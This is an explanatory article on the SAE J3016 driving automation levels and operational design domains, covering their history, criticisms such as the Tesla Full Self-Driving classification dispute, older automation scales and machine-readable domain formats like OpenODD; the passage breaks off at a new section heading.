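# Operational design domains and SAE automation levels as a template for bounding the autonomy of robots and AI agents

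## The driving task, the six levels and the operating domain

SAE J3016 is a technical standard from SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by which parts of driving a human does and which a machine does. A level doesn't specify where or when the machine can do its part, so J3016 pairs it with an operational design domain (hereafter, the domain), the conditions for which the maker designed an automation feature, such as motorways in dry weather or one district of a city by day. Carmakers and regulators routinely use this vocabulary, and people who work on ships, drones and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) have borrowed from it.

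The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which contains 41 pages of definitions, notes and worked examples.

### The driving task and the three actors

The levels divide up a single job, the dynamic driving task. This is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and it has six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
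3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Engineers group the third and fourth subtasks of driving as "object and event detection and response". In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called this the tough part of the technical challenge.

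The dynamic driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE International bases this exclusion on a division of driving effort from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Operational effort consists of split-second, almost reflexive corrections to steering and braking. Tactical effort covers manoeuvring during the trip: whether to overtake, when to change lanes, what speed to choose. Strategic effort is trip planning. The dynamic driving task includes operational and tactical effort and leaves strategic effort to the user. Software can also do some of the planning, such as computing the routes, timing and even destinations of a driverless taxi fleet, but it does so for purposes set by the fleet's dispatcher.

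Automation counts towards a level only if it is sustained, meaning that it keeps working during and between external events. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, qualifies for Level 1.

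The human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle are the three actors in the driving task. The distinction between the last two is partly a modelling convenience, because they may run on the same processor in a real car. Other vehicle equipment can warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but it does not change what the human has to do, so the levels depend on how the driving task is divided between the user and the automation system. An actor's role is what the design expects of it, regardless of what happens in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

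### The six levels

The fallback is what the human or the system does after a failure, or after conditions move outside the operating domain. Five questions determine a feature's level. Does the system control either steering or speed? Does it control both at once? Does it also detect and respond to objects and events? Does it also perform the fallback? Does a domain limit it?

| Level | Name | Steering, accelerating and braking | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
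|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two: steering or speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
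| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver support. At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software can together perform the whole dynamic driving task, and SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels.

Drivers can easily misjudge the step from Level 2 to Level 3, because the car steers and brakes by itself at both levels. A Level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, and there are some it cannot recognise, so the driver must supervise it constantly and handle what it can't. Wendling's example in the SAE International interview was Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free feature. It is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. A camera therefore checks the driver's face,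 and the feature switches itself off if the driver's attention lapses.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the person in the driver's seat is a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must be able to respond to an alert. SAE International calls this state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. For example, a person can notice a telephone ringing without having watched it. Level 3 depends heavily on whether people can stay receptive.

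A Level 4 feature does not depend on the human for safety, though it may still depend on them to finish the journey. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, says the user of a Level 3 feature must drive when prompted in order to stay safe, while the user of a Level 4 feature in a car that people can also drive must do so in order to reach the destination. For example, the user of a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger while it drives, and may be asleep when the motorway ends. The feature may sound an alert, but if the user does not wake, it brings the car to a safe stop without help.

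Only the domain separates Level 4 from Level 5. A taxi that drives itself around one city centre with nobody at the wheel is Level 4, so calling it fully automated is a mistake. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human reasonably could. It would still be Level 5 if it had to pull over and wait in conditions that neither could handle, such as a white-out snowstorm. Legal and commercial limits do not lower the level either. A system able to handle every road in the United States would remain Level 5 even if the law kept it from crossing into Canada.

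### The domain, the fallback and the safe stop

The operational design domain may restrict weather, geography and time of day, and it may require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. Other bodies have since drawn up standard lists of such attributes. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only within a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A feature has one domain, however many variables define it, and will work as designed only while every variable is within bounds. The vehicle in the example is outside its domain on the base after dark or on a public road at noon. Most such limits reflect what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that a maker may also set them for revenue or risk management reasons.

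A feature's level defines how the driving task is divided between the driver and the system, and its operating domain defines the conditions in which the feature is designed to work. The two are independent, so a full description needs both, except at Levels 0 and 5, which have no domain limits. The standard calls the combination a usage specification, for example "Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centres". At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether using the feature is appropriate. Level 3 and 4 features must enforce their own limits by refusing to engage outside the domain and by reacting when they are about to leave it.

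Leaving the operating domain, called a domain exit, is one of the two triggers for the fallback. The other is a failure that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 feature is driving through a motorway traffic jam when it meets a crash scene that it cannot handle. It alerts the fallback-ready user, who takes over, steers around the wreckage and continues the trip.

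The alert in that story is a request to intervene. When it is issued, the fallback-ready user is supposed to perform the fallback promptly, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds. In another example, a Level 3 system loses one of its radar sensors and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues the request and drives at reduced speed while the user gets ready. Some failures, such as a burst tyre, produce no request, and under the standard the user is expected to feel the car pull to one side and act on that.

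A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle operating within a city-centre boundary set on a digital map. After a system failure, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks, and summons help. Stopping in the current lane can also qualify, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

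A system may be able to drive but not to perform the fallback, which keeps some capable features at Level 3. Wendling described a car that senses a failure and pulls over by itself when there is a shoulder. If the same failure happens on a bridge without shoulders, the car needs the human to take over. The feature stays at Level 3, however often it achieves a minimal risk condition, because it cannot guarantee one in every case within its domain.

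The human involved may be nowhere near the vehicle. Speaking to SAE International, Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The vehicle signals a person in an operations centre, who can help in two ways, though the passengers might not notice the difference. If the person steers the vehicle past by joystick, this is remote driving, and the vehicle's feature is Level 3 because it relied on a human to drive. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the feature can be Level 4.

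### One trip at five levels

A single automation system can deliver several features at different levels, using much of the same hardware and software. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control (Level 1), motorway driving assistance (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature for motorways (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4).

A commuter with such a car backs out of her drive with the assistance features switched off, at Level 0. On the main road she turns on adaptive cruise control, which manages her speed while she steers and watches the road. This is Level 1. On the motorway she turns on the driving assistance, which also keeps the car in its lane, and the car is now at Level 2. She is still the driver, because she has to watch the road and correct the system.

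Then the traffic slows to a crawl, the conditions the maker designed the jam feature for. When she engages it, she changes from a driver to a fallback-ready user and can answer her messages. Some miles later the jam clears, which takes the car out of the feature's domain. The car issues a request to intervene, and she drives the rest of the way. She gets out at the car park entrance and sends the car to find a space. It parks itself at Level 4 with nobody inside, and she is now what the standard calls a dispatcher.

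The driver's duties changed during the trip because she used different features of the same car. J3016 therefore assigns levels to features and advises against the term "automated vehicles". It also distinguishes a vehicle equipped with a Level 3 system from one that such a system is currently operating. In ordinary speech, "a Level 3 car" usually means a car equipped with the system, though its owner may drive it at Level 0 most of the time.

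### Origin and editions

The scheme began around 2010, when the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) set up a project group to find out how German law would treat cars that took over more of the driving. To have something definite to assess, the group sorted automation by the tasks left to the driver. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues and first published in 2012, sets out the resulting five classes: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. The boundary between the top two is the same as J3016's current boundary between Level 3 and Level 4. Under high automation, the driver must take over when prompted because the system, unlike a fully automated one, cannot reach a minimal risk condition from every starting state.

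SAE's task force largely adopted these classes, added a sixth for driving without domain limits, and changed the names to accommodate it. The change can mislead readers of the older literature, because German "high automation" corresponds to J3016's "conditional automation", and German "full automation" to J3016's "high automation".

The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was published on 16 January 2014 and defined only the top three levels in detail. It used the term "driving mode" where later editions use "operational design domain". The committee dropped the older term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that make up a domain. The September 2016 edition (SAE International, 2016) kept the names and numbers of the levels and clarified what separates the lower ones. Mobility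 Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE definitions in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, departing from the wording that its road-safety agency, NHTSA, had issued in 2013.

Another edition followed in June 2018. A joint group from SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the current edition, dated April 2021, and ISO published a technically equivalent version that August as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The group removed American jargon, clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, and added terms for remote assistance and remote driving. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) trace a similar widening of scope over the standard's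 first ten years, from technical vocabulary to the roles of humans and then to fleets and remote-assistance centres.

The April 2021 edition is still current. A joint revision began on 8 August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, but neither SAE nor ISO has published it yet. Trucks and buses above 10,000 pounds now have a separate document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), which also assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged.

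## What a level number tells and what it leaves out

A J3016 level indicates which parts of driving a feature's maker expects the machine to do and which it leaves to a person. People, including carmakers, journalists and lawmakers, often treat the level as a test result or a grade, although SAE International rejects both readings in the standard. Much of the criticism of the scheme stems from these misreadings.

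### How a feature gets its level

The five questions about a feature are asked in order. The first "no" among the first four sets the feature's level, from Level 0 for a "no" to the first question to Level 3 for a "no" to the fourth. A feature with four "yes" answers is Level 4 if its domain has limits and Level 5 if it does not.

A feature for slow motorway traffic that steers and controls speed at the same time is at least Level 2. It reaches Level 3 if its maker designed it to handle the traffic without supervision. It must also reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever necessary to qualify as Level 4. It cannot be Level 5, because it works only in slow motorway traffic.

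A feature has exactly one level. SAE International rules out labels such as "partial Level 4" and fractions such as 2.5, because the level is meant to specify whether the human or the system does each driving task. The driver of a "Level 2.5" car could not tell from the label whether to watch the road. The industry still uses the term "Level 2+", as the vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. It usually means a Level 2 feature that can also make turns at junctions or stop for red lights.

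All the questions concern the design, so nobody can answer them just by watching the car. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The maker assigns it, based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. The level depends on what the maker was counting on the human to do. In Koopman's example, a car crosses the United States without its driver once intervening, but the feature is still Level 2 if the maker intended a person to be there in case something went wrong.

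Poor workmanship or performance does not change a feature's level either. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot drive, and a prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A level is therefore not evidence of safety. SAE International describes the scheme as a convention that imposes no requirements, and warns against calling a feature unsafe because it falls short of a particular level.

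### The airport shuttle and the car in traffic

Because the level and the domain are independent, adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed.

SAE International compares an airport shuttle with a car to show that a higher level number doesn't mean a harder technical problem. Driverless shuttles, which have carried passengers between terminals for decades, are Level 4. They follow a fixed course, barriers keep everything else out, and the weather hardly affects them. Building a Level 3 car that drives on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, is much harder. Its level is lower because it still needs a person to take over when asked.

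The shuttle's engineers simplified the driving by enclosing the track with barriers. Passengers have good reason to trust the shuttle to run unsupervised there, but they wouldn't if the same shuttle ran on a city street. Without knowing the domain, people can't use the level to rank how capable systems are or how far to trust them.

SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combined the system's role and its operational domain into one set of levels. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system another task, while the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the domain. The standard also describes domains in less detail than roles, because so many domains are possible. A parking feature and a city taxi service can therefore both be "Level 4" with little else in common.

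### The numbers as a ladder

One criticism of numbering the levels from 0 to 5 is that it makes full automation seem the natural goal. On this view, the scheme suggests that automation advances step by step, that each step simply removes some human work, and that more automation is better. It also directs attention to sensors and software, when changes to the road might do as much good. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, has run without onboard drivers since 1987, using fairly simple control technology on tracks closed to other traffic. Level 5 may also be unreachable. In 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, said he was not sure anyone would ever achieve it.

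SAE International says the levels are nominal rather than ordinal. The numbers are names, like those of bus routes, and don't imply an order of merit, sophistication or deployment. A maker can build a Level 4 feature without first building a Level 3 one, and some engineers consider Level 3 harder to make safe because people are slow to take back control.

The level numbers are partly a ranking, since each level up to 4 keeps the system's tasks from the level below and adds one. The standard's account of its origins lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among the changes SAE made to the German classes. Within a fixed domain, a system with a higher number does more. It isn't necessarily better or safer, but numbers encourage that inference in a way that the plain names of the German classes did not.

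### Classification by intent: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

If the maker's intent determines the level, the maker can choose the label with the lighter legal burden. Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. In what Koopman calls the "Level 2 loophole", a company involves a person somewhere in the driving, declares the feature Level 2, escapes those laws and can blame that person for a crash. A bystander could not tell a Level 4 prototype with a test driver from a Level 2 car with an attentive owner, because the difference is, in Koopman's words, "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer".

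The best-known dispute concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional feature on Tesla's electric cars. FSD drives on city streets and motorways under the supervision of a person in the driver's seat. In late 2020, while a small group of drivers was trying out an early version, Tesla wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that, according to one letter, the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, among other things. A December letter, quoted by the news site The Deep Dive, added that Tesla expected no changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task, so the final release would "continue to be" Level 2.

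Tesla's website, however, described to customers a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), the law professor William Widen and Koopman compared this wording with J3016's definition of Level 4. They matched "short and long distance trips" to the requirement for sustained driving, "almost all circumstances" to a domain, and "no action required" to both the driving task and the fallback. J3016 forbids makers to call a Level 4 design Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. Widen and Koopman concluded that the test version of FSD, which about 2,000 customers then had, was Level 4. If Tesla had meant users to perform the fallback, it would have been Level 3, which California also regulates. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving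 Beta Release Comply with Law?*, they urged state transport departments to classify it accordingly.

Their reading of the letters is less convincing. They took the December letter to concern only a future public release, which would leave the level of the test version open. But a feature can only "continue to be" Level 2 if it is Level 2 already, and Tesla's remark about responsibility is a statement of intent. So Tesla described its design differently to the regulator and to customers, and J3016 has no rule for deciding which description counts. According to a DMV memo reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), Tesla's staff also told the department they could not say whether the software would improve fast enough to reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, as Tesla's chief executive had predicted.

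In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) proposed two labels, a functional level for what a developer assumes its system can do now and an aspirational level for what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally driver assistance and aspirationally automated driving, a description that fits the evidence better than either level number alone. Smith argued that California's testing rules applied to FSD despite its functional level, because legislators had written them for unfinished systems that still need a human driver. One obstacle to this argument was that the state's regulations referred to an older edition of J3016, which lacked the clause on test vehicles.

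One reply to the criticism of classification by intent is that a developer that states a level and a domain makes the public a promise about what the feature can do, as *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it. Anyone can hold a company to a promise of Level 4, including its commitment to handle the fallback. This helps against makers who overstate a feature's level, but does little about those who understate it, because a Level 2 label promises so little.

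Level 2 features still face some oversight. In an information request, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, described FSD as a "partial automation system" and used J3016's definitions to specify what it was investigating. Tesla has told the agency that Actually Smart Summon, which drives an empty car to its owner, is also Level 2. But NHTSA investigates products already on the road, while California requires a company to get a permit before it deploys an autonomous vehicle.

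Koopman wants regulators to cover advanced Level 2 features whatever level the maker declares, including any vehicle whose motion someone can control remotely. An earlier blog post, *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), suggests defining Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also change the car's route through junctions or interchanges, and regulating it like Level 3. Inspectors could observe whether a car does this, which they cannot do with the maker's intent. But the rule would also cover features whose makers sincerely intend drivers to supervise them.

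### The California case over Tesla's marketing

Widen and Koopman had pointed out in a JURIST commentary that if Tesla denied any intent to build a Level 3 or 4 feature, then the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) was misleading. California's DMV eventually filed accusations along those lines in November 2023, over Tesla's advertising of both FSD and Autopilot, its more basic assistance feature.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, and on 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both names misled buyers and broke state law. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them, and still cannot. The DMV objected to the marketing and did not dispute the Level 2 classification. The judge wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed a tradition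 of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing, and was already calling the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would avoid the suspension.

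By then Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported that Tesla's lawyers called the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" in a filing dated 13 February. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no judgment.

Customers have had less success than the state. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian owners to sue Tesla as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The ruling does not decide whether the advertising was misleading.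 The owners have asked the full court to review it (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla also plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its driverless-taxi fleet, which operates within mapped boundaries (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). If the cars can perform their own fallback there, the same car will have a Level 4 feature inside those zones and a Level 2 feature elsewhere.

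### The work that people and machines do together

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticized the use of level scales for military robots. It found that people often misread the scales, taking autonomy to mean handing a complete task to a computer and assuming that a vehicle operates at one level throughout. The board advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels and study how people and computers share the work over the course of a mission.

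Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that autonomy includes both the ability to manage without help and the freedom to act without permission, and that a machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. They also argued that when a machine takes over one part of a person's job, the rest of the job changes. In Level 2 driving, for example, the person stops steering and starts supervising a machine, which drivers of ordinary cars never had to do. Koopman therefore prefers to call this person a supervisor.

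In defence of J3016, its purpose is narrower: to specify who is responsible for watching the road at a given moment. Drivers and courts need to know this, and vague talk of teamwork could leave nobody watching. The standard also defines the user's role at every level. The criticism has more force when engineers use the level as a design guide, because two Level 2 features can differ greatly in how well they keep the driver attentive. One might track the driver's eyes and slow the car when the driver looks away, while the other does neither.

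### Older scales and a newer one

Scales of automation existed long before automated cars. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed one for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten steps, as later researchers usually summarise them, describe how a person and a computer share a decision:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
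3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The upper half of this scale depends on approval, veto and notice, which don't affect a J3016 level. A car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it is at step 5 on the 1978 scale, and one that changes lanes and then displays a message is at step 7. Both can be Level 2 under J3016 if the driver supervises. The older scale, however, includes neither a domain nor a fallback. A computer at step 7 might be acting in a laboratory tank or in the open sea, and the number doesn't indicate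 what happens if it fails.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own degree of automation, so a system gets a profile instead of a single number. A night-vision display, for example, automates much of the first function and leaves the choice of action to the driver. J3016 groups detection and response together, so its levels don't reflect that difference. The three researchers intended their model as a design aid, and asked designers to consider how each choice would affect a person's workload, awareness and skills, and to be cautious about automating decisions where errors have serious consequences. A profile is harder to advertise than a single number, and Sheridan later doubted that scales of this kind could become practical design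 tools.

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a simpler vocabulary in 2023. Its four classes are "eyes-on/hands-on", "eyes-on/hands-off", "eyes-off/hands-off" and "no driver", and the company pairs them with a domain, such as motorways. The scheme separates hands-on from hands-off driving, which J3016 can place together at Level 2. Mobileye lists separately the requirement that the car stop safely if the driver ignores a request to take over, because "eyes off" does not specify this. A feature's maker still decides which class it belongs to. But the class is also an instruction to the driver, so a company that told regulators "eyes on" while advertising trips that needed no action from the driver would contradict itself in words any buyer could understand.

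## How an operating domain is written down

Engineers write an operating domain as a list of attributes, such as road type, speed and rainfall, with the allowed values of each. The list for a real car can run to several pages, whereas an automation level is a single digit. The car is within its domain only when every attribute is within its limits at the same time.

Suppose a domain has n attributes. Call the set of allowed values for the first A₁, for the second A₂ and so on, and write the actual situation as s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). The simplest kind of domain is then

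D = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

and s lies in D only if s₁ is in A₁, s₂ is in A₂, and so on up to sₙ. J3016's military-base vehicle has three attributes: place, light and speed.

On a graph of two numerical attributes, such a domain is a rectangle. Real domains are often less regular, because the limit on one attribute depends on another. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft international standard on domains, gives the example of a car with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. This car's domain includes driving at 60 km/h and driving in rain, but not driving at 60 km/h in rain. In general, D can be any subset of the possible situations, as long as there is a rule for telling whether each situation is in it.

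### A common list of attributes

Makers need a shared set of attributes so that their domains can be compared. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts attributes into three groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published this taxonomy as PAS 1883. The international standard ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), uses the same three groups. Both documents are mainly for Levels 3 and 4.

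Scenery is everything that stays in one place, including roads, junctions, signs and roadworks. An opening bridge counts as scenery because its location doesn't change when it opens. Scenery also includes zones, such as school zones and areas where tall buildings block the satellite signal a car uses for positioning. Environmental conditions are mostly weather and light, though ISO adds wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, which are other road users and the car itself. The car's speed is one of the attributes.

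Each group divides into finer attributes. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface. The types include motorways, minor roads and car parks. A maker can stop at any level of detail, but a broad entry commits it to everything under that entry, so a maker that lists only "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. If its car can handle only light rain, which the ISO draft puts at less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, the maker has to write that limit into the domain.

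Buyers can write domains as well. A city council that wants a driverless shuttle service can use the same attributes to describe the conditions the service must operate in, and then compare its list with the manufacturer's.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

No one lists every attribute of an operating domain, so the domain needs a default for the ones left out. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that sets data standards for vehicle development, calls the two possible defaults restrictive and permissive. A permissive default includes anything the file doesn't list, while a restrictive default excludes it, so a car with a blank file may not drive anywhere.

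ASAM recommends the restrictive default for a domain as a whole. Its argument comes from a British project on test scenarios, which pointed out that real roads contain conditions nobody has modelled. Engineers cannot have designed a feature for a condition they did not foresee, so such a condition should count as outside the feature's domain.

An author who forgets an entry in a restrictive list keeps the car out of some conditions it could handle, but forgetting an exclusion in a permissive list may send the car into conditions that nobody tested. The permissive default is more convenient for wide domains, which have fewer exceptions than permissions. A single rule can combine the two defaults, as in "rural roads except motorways".

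Numerical attributes need explicit limits under either default. If a permissive domain has no limit on lane width, it could include a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for an ordinary car.

### A format that software can check

OpenODD is ASAM's machine-readable format for operating domains. ASAM (2022) announced the concept in February 2022, partly to help makers and authorities decide whether a car may drive in an authority's area. Version 1.0.0 followed on 3 April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), an author can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in a language for test scenarios, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented lists, and software can convert between these formats. Each file combines a taxonomy with rules that include or exclude conditions.

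The concept paper explores two styles of rule. In one, the rule `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain` lets a car use motorways only when it is not raining. Every rule must be either true or false, because the car needs a definite answer about whether it may keep driving. The format can optionally record probabilities, but the boundary itself is not probabilistic.

ASAM gives an invented example of comparing a city's driving conditions with those a car is designed for. The city's list includes traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, heavy traffic, fog, rain and snow, and it excludes lorries. The car drives itself at up to 50 km/h, and its makers excluded heavy traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The speed difference alone doesn't rule the car out, because a car can travel at 50 km/h among faster vehicles if it can cope with them. Cyclists are a problem even though they aren't on the city's list, because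 the city excluded only lorries. The car also can't handle the city's heavy traffic, fog and snow, so it may not drive itself there.

A program can make this kind of check while a car is driving. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, describe a tool that turns YAML files into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Their example is a parking assistant with two rules:

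- Include: the parking lot is more than 12 metres long and on a curve.
- Exclude: the surface has a puddle or snow on it, and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane.

The current situation is a curved lot 13 metres long, covered in snow, on the shoulder. It satisfies the first rule but also matches the exclusion, so the solver reports that the car is outside its domain. Snow alone would not have excluded the lot, because the exclusion requires both a bad surface and a bad location.

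Even without a current situation to test, the solver can check whether any possible situation would satisfy the rules. If none would, the rules contain a contradiction. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against domains with as many as 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Checking the logic is therefore fairly easy, but it is harder for the car to determine from its sensors whether there is snow on the ground.

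### The domain of Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 motorway feature for the S-Class and EQS saloons. Germany approved it in December 2021 and California issued a permit in June 2023, but WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz has left it out of the facelifted 2026 S-Class.

The basic conditions concern the road. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) specifies a divided highway with at least two lanes in each direction and no junctions except slip roads. The car's sensors must be able to detect the lane markings, and there must be no tunnels, toll booths or traffic lights. Von Hugo's German presentation *Auf dem Weg zum Automatisierten Fahren* (2023) gives much the same list. Mercedes-Benz marks qualifying stretches on a detailed digital map, and DRIVE PILOT will not engage anywhere else. Weather and temporary roadworks can still rule out a stretch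 that the map allows.

| Condition | Germany, first version | Germany, added in 2025 | California and Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved motorway | Approved motorway, right-hand lane | Approved divided highway |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Traffic | Dense or congested | Flowing | Dense |
| Vehicle ahead | Required | Required | Required, at a suitable distance |
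| Light | Daylight | Daylight | Daylight |
| Weather | Dry, not too cold | Good weather | No precipitation, not too cold |

The American owner's manual, Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2022), adds many smaller conditions. The feature may not work if there is a pedestrian near the road or an emergency vehicle with its siren on. It may also be unavailable if the car has a roof rack, an open bonnet, folded mirrors or too little washer fluid, or if the driver is wearing dark glasses that hide the eyes from the cabin camera. The driver is unlikely to notice the difference, but the condition about glasses is a separate requirement for switching the feature on and not part of the domain, since ISO leaves the driver's role out of the domain.

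Such a long list makes products hard to compare. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, considered the ISO scheme too detailed for this purpose and reduced a domain to one line of code. Theirs for the original Drive Pilot is:

`DE US | ★ | H | LD | v3 | vehicle ahead, no glare`

This code stands for Germany and the United States, any mix of road users, highways without roadworks, daylight and dry conditions, and speeds below 60 km/h. When they tried the car themselves, it asked the driver to take over before roadworks and whenever it detected a wet road, cold or glare. The code is easy to read, but its categories are coarse. The American version's limit of 40 mph is slightly above 60 km/h, and a car limited to 95 km/h would share a category with one that could drive at nearly 130 km/h.

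In December 2024, the German authorities approved the software update that raised the top speed to 95 km/h. According to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz increases top speed of its Level 3 automated driving system*, the faster mode works in flowing traffic, in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle, and drivers kept the older option for dense traffic. The update therefore added a second region to the domain, with its own speed limit and lane rule.

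The update left the approved network at 13,191 kilometres of motorway, but drivers no longer had to wait for a traffic jam to use the feature. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) promised that customers could therefore use it more often and for longer.

### How much driving time is left

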